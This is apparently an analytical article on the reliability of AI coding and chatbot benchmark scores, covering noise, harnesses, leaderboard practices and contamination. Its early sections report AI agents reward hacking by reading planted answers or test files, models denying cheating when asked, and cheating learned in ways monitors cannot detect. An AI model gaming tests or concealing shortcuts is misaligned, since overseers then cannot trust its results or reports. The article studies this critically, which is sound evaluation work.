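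The share of successes that come from shortcuts also depends on how hard the tasks are. Suppose that 16% of tasks are hackable and that a model takes the shortcut on a quarter of the hackable tasks it can't solve, so that it falsely passes 4% of all the tasks it can't solve (*a* = 4%). Shortcuts then account for 1% of its successes on a benchmark where it really solves 80% of the tasks, and 14% on one where it solves only 20%. A high rate on METR's longest tasks can therefore occur without an unusually strong tendency to cheat.

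The 16% figure is also not an upper limit. The *Terminal Wrench* attackers mostly found weak tests, but a copied fix can pass even a perfect test. On a benchmark built from public projects, nearly every task may have an answer that an agent can reach, which is how the rate for Opus 4.8 could get to 63%.

Some researchers plant a shortcut in every task, so the rate at which models use it directly estimates *u*. *BAITBENCH* (2026) did this with machine-learning tasks in which the shortcut was optional. Two AI judges classed 57% of runs as reward hacking, and model averages ranged from 21% for a Kimi model to 76% for a Claude Opus model. If models took shortcuts 57% of the time on a benchmark where 16% of the unsolved tasks were hackable, *a* would be about 9%. Planted shortcuts are probably easier to notice than accidental ones, so 9% is more likely to be too high than too low.

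### What reviewers of trajectories miss

Outsiders can check a score by reviewing the model's runs only if somebody publishes them. Poolside released every trajectory from its final evaluations of Laguna S 2.1, but this isn't standard practice.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warns that even reviewers with access to a model's runs can miss infrequent cheating if they only spot-check them. If a model cheats in 1% of runs, a reviewer who reads 50 of them has about a 60% chance of seeing no cheating. CAISI instead built an AI tool to search its past evaluations for cheating.

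AI reviewers miss cases of cheating too. In 2025, METR compared two ways of finding cheating in runs by an older Claude model: inspecting unusually high scores and having a language model review the runs. Both methods found the same two cases, the language model found two more, and inspecting high scores found one that the language model had missed. Based on this overlap, a standard estimate puts the true total at about six (3 × 4 ÷ 2), compared with the five found. That estimate assumes that the methods miss cases independently, and it is based on very few cases. METR concluded that its count could be a significant underestimate.

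AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. A judge therefore cannot rely on a model's own account alone and has to examine what the model did, such as which files it opened.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* automates part of this. It modifies Terminal-Bench tasks so that reading a planted solution or the test files triggers a flag. Every flag marks a real access, so false alarms aren't a concern. But it detects only the planted shortcuts, so its rates are minimums.

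Reviewers also define reward hacking differently. METR counted o3 as reward hacking when it tried to read answers that did not exist. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lets an agent pass if it searches for a solution, finds nothing and then does the work itself. The firm's published rate covers only attempts that passed the tests and that it then reset to zero. On a benchmark graded pass or fail, a rate of 3% therefore means that reward hacking would have added 3 percentage points to the score.

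A low rate could also mean that shortcuts have become harder to see. METR warns that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect.

### Remembered answers

Sealing the environment does not stop a model from using answers it learned in training. To look for such answers, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had the task description, the developers' fix and the tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. Researchers reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

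All three models reproduced details of some tasks. From a task's identification number alone, Gemini gave parts of the description and the exact fix, including line numbers. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Given a fragment of one description, GPT-5.2 named the function the developers had changed and the condition they had added.

These examples prove that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI gives no rates, so the examples do not show how much memory contributed to any score. The probe also left out reasoning models, which usually score highest, and a model that can recite a fix when pressed may not use it when working on the task.

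The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are better evidence that memory affects results. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the instruction does not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that such a parameter might have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2, and its solution included the parameter. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark. Memory may not explain all of them, but it may also have helped with tasks that were solvable anyway.

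Even the Django example is ambiguous, because a programmer who knew Django well might also remember the parameter, and nobody would call that cheating. Researchers need a comparison to separate knowledge of a project from exposure to the benchmark. AI Engineer (2026) summarises a talk by Heiner of Surge, which sells data to AI developers. Surge compared how well Claude Opus remembered SWE-bench Verified with how well it remembered other material from the same projects. Heiner said there was "very clear evidence" that the model had memorized much of the benchmark, but the published summary gives no figures, and Surge could gain if AI developers lost faith in public benchmarks.

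Developers differ in what they tell readers about shortcuts and remembered answers. Anthropic checked Claude Mythos Preview's score by filtering out tasks the model might have remembered. According to Heiner, though, Anthropic's later document for Opus 4.8 gives a SWE-bench score without disclosing the contamination that Surge found. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench scores. Jain warns readers not to rely on the normal SWE-Bench Pro score of Cursor's own model, but the concern is copying during the run rather than remembering answers.

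Filtering out remembered tasks is a reasonable check, but it needs a rule for what counts as remembered. A small bug may have only one natural fix, so a model that worked it out and a model that recalled it could write the same line. A filter strict enough to remove every remembered answer from the score would also discard real successes.

Poolside had firmer grounds for ruling out memory when Laguna S 2.1 proved Erdős problem 397, a result about products of binomial coefficients. Another model first proved it in January 2026, after Laguna's knowledge cutoff of November 2025. Laguna's proof also used a different construction, with eight terms where the published one had six. This kind of evidence is unavailable for most benchmark answers, because they are older than the model and leave less room for originality.

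### Old tasks and fresh ones

Researchers can use new problems to test whether a model is remembering answers, without inspecting what it has memorized. If the model does much worse on new problems than on equally difficult old ones, it probably remembered some of the old ones. However, it is hard to show that the two sets are equally difficult.

SWE-rebench draws its problems from programming work too recent for models to have seen in training. *SWE-rebench February Results* reports that the top six models were within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified but nearly six points apart on the newer problems. Contamination or faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified could have hidden real differences between the models. Based on OpenAI's audit, the faulty tests would limit a model with no inside knowledge to about 84%, not far above the roughly 80% these models scored.

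DeepSWE can be compared with SWE-Bench Pro in a similar way. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes it as 113 problems in five programming languages, drawn from private code to reduce the risk of contamination. Poolside collected several models' scores on both benchmarks.

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | 70.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 53.3% |
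| Laguna S 2.1 | 59.4% | 40.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max | 55.4% | 9.0% |

The last three models are about six points apart on the older benchmark and 44 points apart on DeepSWE. DeepSeek's 46-point drop is not a reliable measure of contamination. DeepSWE's tasks take longer and are harder to solve partially, so a model that loses track during long tasks would also do badly. The harnesses differ too, and Poolside ran Laguna in its own.

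A cleaner test would pair each old task with a new one that people find equally hard, then run both in the same harness. It would also include some models trained before the old tasks were published. If only the later models did better on the old tasks than on the new ones, contamination would be the likely cause.

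## Developers who report their own scores: incentive models and leaderboard studies

Reward hacking and remembered answers can inflate a score without the developer intending it. Developers also make deliberate choices that affect scores, such as what to train a model on, how many versions to test and which results to publish. A high score helps sell a model, so these choices are unlikely to be neutral. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviewed about 100 studies and listed misaligned incentives and the gaming of results among the systemic flaws of benchmarking.

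### Why rewarding a score makes it less informative

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

A benchmark score depends partly on the ability being tested and partly on factors specific to the test, such as familiarity with its format. Suppose differences in ability give models' scores a standard deviation of 5 points, and test-specific factors independently add variation with a standard deviation of 2. Ability then explains 25/(25 + 4), or 86%, of the variance in scores. Once a high score brings in customers, some developers will put a lot of effort into the test-specific factors and others will not. If the standard deviation from those factors rises to 5 points, ability explains only half of the variance,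 so scores are weaker evidence of ability even though they may be higher than before.

As with verifier errors, the ranking suffers because the effect differs between models.

A developer can raise its model's SWE-bench score by making the model better at programming, which also helps customers, or by training it on the benchmark's format. Microsoft (2026) contrasts that format, fixing a reported issue, with a customer's request for a new feature that uses three internal libraries and follows the team's conventions. A model trained on the format improves at it faster than at the customer's work. The developer can do this training without using the test problems, in which case a check for contamination would find nothing. Koyejo says the practice is not cheating but still distorts rankings, because developers do it to different degrees.

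A developer can also leave the model unchanged and publish only its best results. Other people can sometimes tell what raised a score. A real gain in ability should appear on differently designed tests of the same ability, while a gain from practising the format mostly will not. A gain from selecting lucky results should disappear when somebody reruns the test on the same model.

### A game between an evaluator and a developer

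In *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), Truong, Wang and colleagues analyse narrow training as a game between two players. The evaluator runs a benchmark and wants models to do well on every task society needs, weighted by importance. The developer wants only the highest published score. Neither knows every task that matters, and the developer may know some that the evaluator doesn't, because companies build their own private tests.

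The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and score them. The developer then trains a model, after which the evaluator chooses tasks by the announced rule and publishes the score.

Suppose society cares equally about fixing bugs, writing documentation and setting up servers, but the evaluator has tests for only the first two. If it publishes those tests, the developer will train for bugs and documentation. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can rule out this problem when the evaluator's knowledge is incomplete, because the set could always omit an important task, which the developer would then neglect. This is a worst-case result, and the actual harm depends on how much the missing task matters and whether training on the others improves performance on it anyway.

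Now suppose the evaluator keeps its tests secret and draws one at random after the developer finishes training. The developer's best strategy is to maximize its average score over the tasks it thinks might come up. If it believes a server task is as likely as a bug or documentation task, it will train for all three, even though the evaluator has no server task. Secrecy works in this example because the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows. A developer that guessed correctly would train only for bugs and documentation, as before.

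Truong and colleagues also limit how far the result can fall short of the best achievable model:

shortfall ≤ 4 × *B* × TV

Here *B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task. TV, the total variation distance, measures from 0 to 1 how far the developer's beliefs about which tasks will come up differ from what society needs. If they match exactly, there is no shortfall. If the developer expects bugs and documentation 40% of the time each and servers 20%, TV is about 0.13, and the shortfall could be just over half of *B*. The shortfall can never exceed *B*, so the guarantee is useful only when TV is below 0.25.

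### Leakage and correction over repeated rounds

A score from one random task is very noisy. The evaluator can reduce the noise by drawing more tasks, but the developer then learns more about what the evaluator tests. If the evaluator reveals *k* of the *N* tasks in each of *t* rounds, the upper limit on the shortfall grows in proportion to *kt*/(*kt* + *N*), labeled leakage in the table. The table's figures are for 400 tasks and assume that a model's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks.

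| Tasks revealed per round | Random error in each score | Leakage after 10 rounds | Leakage after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 2% | 20% |
| 4 | 10 points | 9% | 50% |
| 32 | 3.5 points | 44% | 89% |

Revealing fewer tasks slows the leakage but does not stop it. Over enough rounds, the developer works out what the evaluator tests and can specialize in that.

To restore the incentive for broad training, the evaluator has to add tasks from areas it missed. It could find these areas through users' reports of failures, or by checking whether its tests cover enough languages and types of reasoning. In the repeated game, the evaluator finds one gap per round and shifts some of its testing toward that gap. If it shifts 10% each time, the part of the limit that comes from its original bias falls to about 35% of its starting value after ten rounds and 12% after twenty. The developer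 can still learn what the evaluator tests, but specializing in those tasks does less harm because the tests are closer to what society needs. Some error remains because the evaluator finds gaps by chance.

New problems of the same type would not have this effect. They make it harder to memorize answers, but leave the same areas untested.

Research from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems suggests some caution about relying on new tasks. The institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes benchmarks in which people repeatedly collect examples designed to defeat the current models, then fit new models to them. Its researchers proved that progress can stall after a few rounds of this. The set-up differs from Truong and colleagues' game, but in both it matters which tasks people add.

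### The MMLU-Pro test and what the game assumes

Truong and colleagues tested their results in a simulation built from real scores. They used the results of 48 AI test takers on 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, to estimate eight underlying skills and how much each question depended on them. They then simulated a game with 400 questions. The evaluator knew only 90 of these, which covered four of the eight skills.

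When the evaluator published its questions, the developer trained only for the four skills they covered, no matter how many were published. When the evaluator drew questions secretly, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough practice questions came close to the best possible result. In games of 200 rounds, the shortfall kept growing if the evaluator never corrected its coverage, but rose and then fell if it did.

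The simulation shows that the mathematics works with a fairly realistic mix of skills. However, the simulated developer follows the theory's assumptions, so the result is not evidence about how companies behave. The theory assumes a fixed budget of capacity, so that improving one skill makes another worse. If practice at one skill often helps with others, publishing the questions would do less harm.

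The theory also assumes that the developer cares only about its score and acts on definite beliefs about what the evaluator might test. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that these beliefs cannot always be measured and that engineering difficulties may slow a real developer. Evaluators may also struggle to correct their coverage. HELM, a public benchmark collection, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. In the simulation, revealing many questions and updating them slowly produced the worst results, and Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks do this by default.

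### Publishing the best of several results

The developer in this game submits one model and cannot hide its score. Real developers can often test several versions and report only the best result, which raises the published score even if no version is better than the others.

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good model variants, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. If this variation is normally distributed, the highest score will on average be 1.54 standard deviations, or about 3 points, above the variants' true level.

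| Variants tested | Average excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 4.0 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few variants. A rival's model that was truly 2 points better but tested only once would rank below the best of ten variants more often than not.

Variants usually differ in quality, so choosing the highest score also tends to find a better model. If the ten variants' true levels also vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 4.4 points above the average variant. Half of that gap is real improvement and half is luck, so the developer should expect the chosen variant to score about 2.2 points lower on a fresh test.

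The same arithmetic applies to a developer that tries ten harness settings, or runs the same model ten times and reports the best run.

### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied two million comparisons of 243 models on Chatbot Arena, LMArena's leaderboard based on public votes. They found that Meta had tested 27 anonymous model variants shortly before releasing Llama 4 in 2025, and that Google had tested ten in the first three months of that year. LMArena published results only for models that became publicly available, so a developer could test many variants and release the one with the best score.

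To see how much chance could affect rankings, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the difference was within the margin of error, which was about 20 points either way for each copy. That is correct, but a developer allowed to publish only the higher score would still have gained four places by luck. Scores on this leaderboard are close together, and a 17-point lead means voters would prefer the higher-rated model only about 52% of the time.

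The two sides disagree about how much private testing usually helps. Singh and colleagues estimated by simulation that testing 20 variants adds about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives 100 points for ten variants. LMArena fairly objected that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive.

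LMArena's figure implies that chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 5 points per test. The margins of error for the identical copies imply about twice that, assuming they are 95% intervals. With the larger standard deviation, the best of 50 equally good variants would gain about 24 points by luck before fresh votes arrived. The benefit from luck is therefore probably smaller than the simulations suggest, but LMArena's estimate may be too low for variants with fewer votes.

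LMArena also argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is reasonable when the variants really differ, but the best variant on Chatbot Arena is the one its voters like most. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customized for human preference. LMArena then added the publicly released version to the leaderboard as a separate entry.

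### Unequal access to votes and prompts

A developer whose models appear in more comparisons collects more of the public's prompts, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Chatbot Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of comparisons, while the highest rate for the small developer Reka was 3.3%. The operators had also stopped showing 205 models without announcing it, though their official list of retired models had only 47.

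To measure the value of this data, Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of Arena data and other examples. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit on other tasks was limited, as one would expect if the model had mostly learned the test's format.

LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so a gain on it does not prove that the model would gain as much with human voters. Singh and colleagues note that scores on ArenaHard and LMArena's human-voted leaderboard have a correlation of 98.6%. This is weaker support than it seems, because two tests that agree closely can stop agreeing once someone trains a model for one of them.

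Part of the dispute was over what counts as an open model. LMArena said open models accounted for 40.9% of the platform's activity, not the 8.8% it attributed to the study. The figure in Singh and colleagues' study is 8.9%, and it covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

LMArena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to every developer. It had helped Cohere, where many of the study's authors work, to test nine unreleased models in 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories, and concluded that only some developers had known about the option. Both organisations had an interest in the dispute, because Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard and LMArena had its reputation to defend. The study began after Cohere's researchers noticed that one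 of the company's models was appearing less often than rivals.

### What has changed at Arena

Arena has since made its rules stricter. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model that was tested anonymously gets a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after its release. In 2025, LMArena had planned to do this only when a developer tested more than ten models in parallel. A developer that launches a model on Arena before releasing it elsewhere must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Arena also publishes a list of retired models and a log of changes to its methods.

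Developers can still test several variants privately, see the results and withdraw the variants they do not want. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result and to set a public limit, such as three variants at a time. Arena still shares conversations from these tests with developers to help them improve their models.

New votes should remove most of the luck from a preliminary score, though readers may see the score on launch day before that happens. They will not correct for tuning a model to the preferences of Arena's voters, because they come from the same kind of people.

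### Internal benchmarks at product launches

Developers can also report scores on benchmarks that nobody else can run. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives three examples from that year's launches. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 with results from an internal coding evaluation and compared them only with its previous model's. Cursor highlighted Composer 2.5's scores on its own CursorBench.

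OpenAI's announcement gave no Expert-SWE scores for other companies' models. Ganhotra says the announcement also didn't disclose what the benchmark contains or how it was checked, though AI News' *GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's most capable agentic AI model yet* reports that the median task would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Outsiders can infer that OpenAI's new model did better than its old one on some long programming tasks, but they can't use the result to compare it with a rival's model or check whether the verifiers work.

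Developers have good reasons to build such tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both warned in footnotes to their 2026 launches that models may have memorized some of the public SWE-bench tasks. An unpublished benchmark is much less likely to end up in training data, and it can match real use more closely. CursorBench takes its tasks from sessions in Cursor's own product, including vague requests and work across many files, and TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents* reports that the company regularly refreshes them. For someone who plans to use Cursor, these tasks may be more relevant than bug reports from old public projects.

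Private tasks can still leak. Cursor's *Grok 4.5* discloses that an earlier copy of Cursor's code was accidentally included in the model's training data, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. SpaceX controls both Cursor and Grok, according to IDC (2026).

Secrecy also has a different effect with an internal benchmark than in Truong and colleagues' game, where the evaluator hides its tasks from the developer, so the developer has reason to train broadly. With an internal benchmark, the developer is also the evaluator. Even if it keeps the tasks secret from everyone else, it knows what the test covers, can train for that type of work, and can decide whether to publish the result after seeing it.

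CursorBench is more informative than the other two examples because Cursor publishes scores for rival models. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on several independent coding benchmarks but first on CursorBench when every model used its default settings. Cursor may have trained its model for its own test or for its customers' work, and these scores are consistent with either explanation. However, models from Anthropic and Google hold all of the top ten places on Cursor's leaderboard for version 4.0.

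### Why benchmarks have still driven progress

Developers have competed over public benchmarks for decades, yet machine learning has improved enormously. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on the subject, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt notes that researchers put their test data online and tuned models against it for years, when according to statistical theory they should have locked it away. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories.

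Hardt explains that the ranking of models can remain accurate even when their scores do not. Koyejo describes a direct test from 2019, in which researchers collected new pictures for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new pictures, but their order hardly changed. Researchers later built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the leading model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, they got the same ranking.

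To serve as Koyejo's compass, a benchmark only has to rank methods reliably. Researchers can keep the better of two methods and build on it, even if both scores are too high. Benchmarks can also expose methods that do not work. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark on which the most advanced AI systems failed to beat simple statistical methods, a result that contributed to a long decline in funding.

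Hardt does not think that this record applies to today's language models. The models in the ImageNet comparisons were all trained on the same data, whereas developers now train on huge collections that outsiders cannot inspect. A worse model can rank higher because its developer prepared it better for the test. Selective reporting creates the same problem when only some developers do it.

Combining many tests into one ranking has another problem. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular combined benchmarks can change the order of the strongest ones.

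Hardt proposes correcting for unequal preparation by giving every model the same extra training on the test's type of task before comparing them. This takes much less computation than training each model from scratch, and it should remove much of the advantage of having practised the format. But an evaluator can do this only with models it has permission to train, and many leading developers do not release theirs.

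## What researchers and buyers conclude from scores

Readers can conclude too much from a score even when a developer reports it honestly. Part of the problem starts with the researchers who build benchmarks, because readers rely on them to explain what a test measures and how large a score difference must be to matter.

### What benchmark papers leave out

Bean and colleagues checked how often researchers provide that information. They started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out clearly off-topic papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then checked these by hand and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer filled in a questionnaire about the ability tested, the tasks,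 the scoring and the claims.

| What the researchers did | Share of 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they set out to test | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the papers' definitions were of contested ideas such as harmlessness, so only about 41% of the papers had a definition that most researchers would accept. Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with GSM8K, an older set of school mathematics problems. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they want people to be clearer when they treat a high score as evidence of logical reasoning.

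These percentages describe what researchers wrote, and a benchmark can be sound even if its paper doesn't defend it. The coding was also imprecise. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some that appear in product launches.

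*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Fernandez-Llorca and five colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviews about 110 works and groups them under nine kinds of problem. The researchers found the works by starting from one well-known critique of benchmarks and following its references and citations. They left out papers that only proposed or applied a benchmark. The review is a good catalogue of criticisms, but it cannot show how common the problems are, because the researchers selected works that criticize benchmarks.

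One work in the catalogue examined 24 language-model benchmarks and found that no more than ten had repeated evaluations or a report of statistical significance, and only four came with scripts for reproducing the results. Eriksson and colleagues also warn against judging a benchmark by how often it is cited, since it can become a standard simply because the model introduced alongside it became popular. They conclude that benchmarks cannot be the main way to assure policymakers that AI is safe, although the EU's AI Act relies on them for several purposes.

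### A four-task lead on 89 tasks

The lack of statistical tests matters most when scores are close. Suppose two models each attempt a benchmark's 89 tasks once. Model A passes 71 (79.8%) and model B passes 75 (84.3%). On a leaderboard, B has a clear lead of 4.5 points.

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 67 | 4 |
| **A fails** | 8 | 10 |

The models got the same result on 77 tasks, so those tasks can't show which model is better. All the evidence comes from the other 12, where B won eight and A won four. A sign test gives the probability of a split at least that uneven if each model were equally likely to win each of those tasks. The 12 tasks could then turn out in 4,096 equally likely ways. B wins eight or more in 794 of them, and A does in another 794, so the probability is 1,588/4,096, or about 0.39.

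If the models were equally good, a lead like B's would therefore turn up by chance about two times in five, so it is weak evidence that B is better. It is also weak evidence that the models are equal, because an approximate 95% interval for the true difference runs from A being 3 points better to B being 12 points better. To reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05, B would have to win ten of the 12 disagreements, or the benchmark would need just over 300 tasks with the same proportions.

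Agents' scores also vary from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified from three models and two harnesses. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible.

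That benchmark has 500 tasks, and random variation is larger on smaller sets. With 89 equally unpredictable tasks, the standard deviation would be about 3.6 points for one run and 1.6 points for an average of five. Averaging makes a score on those 89 tasks more repeatable, but it adds no new tasks, so most of the uncertainty about how the models would do on others remains.

### The same model on a different computer

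Repeated runs will not reveal an advantage that comes from the set-up, because every run has it. In the experiment mentioned earlier, from *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same, and changing the computing resources moved a Terminal-Bench 2.0 score by six points. The strictest setting stopped a task's environment as soon as it used more than the recommended resources, while the most generous had no cap.

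Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% at the strictest resource limit to 2.1% when agents could use three times the recommended resources. Scores hardly changed over that range, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. When the limit was raised further, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, but scores rose by almost four percentage points because agents could now succeed with methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages or running demanding tests.

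A memory limit can therefore favour one model over another. In one task that requires fitting a statistical model to data, some AI models first install a standard set of data-science packages and run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. Either approach might suit a particular customer, but the customer cannot tell from the score which one the limit favoured.

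The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. With five times the memory, the score rose by 1.54 points across 227 problems, each attempted ten times. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below three points unless the set-ups are documented and matched. It rigorously tested only its own models, so other models could be more or less sensitive to resources.

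Limits on time and output can also affect models unequally. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, most frontier models rarely ran out of time, but Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did, and it also exceeded its cap on output length. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers had not switched on a setting that allows longer outputs, and they say that doing so might have helped. A developer that ran Sonnet 5 with that setting could report a higher score.

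### The same model in a different harness

Changing the harness, also called a scaffold, can have a larger effect. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

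Other differences are smaller. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, reports that Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% and 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified in two independent harnesses, and 80.9% in Anthropic's own report. For Gemini 3 Pro, the developer's score was two points higher than an independent one. The survey attributes these gaps to the harness and related choices, such as how many candidate solutions the system generates before choosing one. Developers may simply know how to get the best from their own models, but a customer with a different harness should expect the lower score.

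Many of these comparisons combine results from different teams, so something besides the harness may have differed. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a more controlled test on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, in which the researchers changed only the option that selects the harness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 11 of 15 tasks in its best harness and 8 in its worst. That difference is too small to be convincing. Even if the results differed on only three tasks, a sign test would give a *p* of 0.25.

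Larger studies agree that the harness affects scores but differ on whether it changes the ranking of models. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a preregistered comparison by Starace of five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks. The comparison found that the harness could change one model's score by up to 28 points. *Mingbird* also cites a study of 66 configurations in which the ranking of models reversed between harnesses. However, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites Ndzomga's evaluation of 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. In that evaluation, changing the harness made scores harder to predict, but the ranking of models stayed stable.

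### Ranking models and ranking complete systems

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, help to explain why such studies can disagree. They analysed 30,859 attempts on 22 agent benchmarks with a method from educational testing that divides the variation in scores by its source. Some of it comes from lasting differences between models. Some arises because a model suits particular tasks, and some because it suits a particular harness. For ranking models on one benchmark, they define reliability as:

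reliability = *M* / (*M* + *T*/*n* + *S*/*k* + *E*/(*nk*))

Here *M* is the variance from lasting differences between models, *T* is the variance from how well models suit particular tasks, *S* is the variance from how well they suit particular harnesses, and *E* is the remaining variance. The benchmark has *n* tasks and uses *k* harnesses. A reliability of 1 means that the ranking reflects only lasting differences between models, and 0 means that it reflects none of them.

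The formula shows the effects and limits of adding tasks. The table uses the invented values *M* = 1, *T* = 5, *S* = 1 and *E* = 3.

| Tasks | Harnesses | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0.61 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.73 |

When models are tested with only two harnesses, part of one model's apparent advantage may come from suiting those two. More tasks won't remove that part, and adding two more harnesses would improve the comparison more than adding any number of tasks.

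The real benchmarks show the same limit. On the nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reliability for ranking underlying models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and adding unlimited tasks would have raised it by at most 0.10. Reliability for ranking complete systems (a model together with its harness) was between 0.94 and 0.99, because a good match between the two is then part of what the buyer gets. Hardy, Azam and colleagues count the same model at two effort settings as two models, because the setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

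They also estimated how similarly two harnesses would rank the same models. The agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing. Rankings could therefore look stable or unstable depending on the benchmark a study used. These estimates are rough because most of the nine benchmarks had only two harnesses. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from almost zero to 0.58.

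Someone who wants to compare models across different kinds of work should look at several benchmarks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

### Four launches in one week

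After the model launches of early September 2026, readers compared scores from different set-ups. Within a week, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all released models and reported results on DeepSWE, the coding benchmark built from private code. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared the announcements.

| Model | Developer | DeepSWE score |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 75.4% |
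| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 73.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 67.4% |

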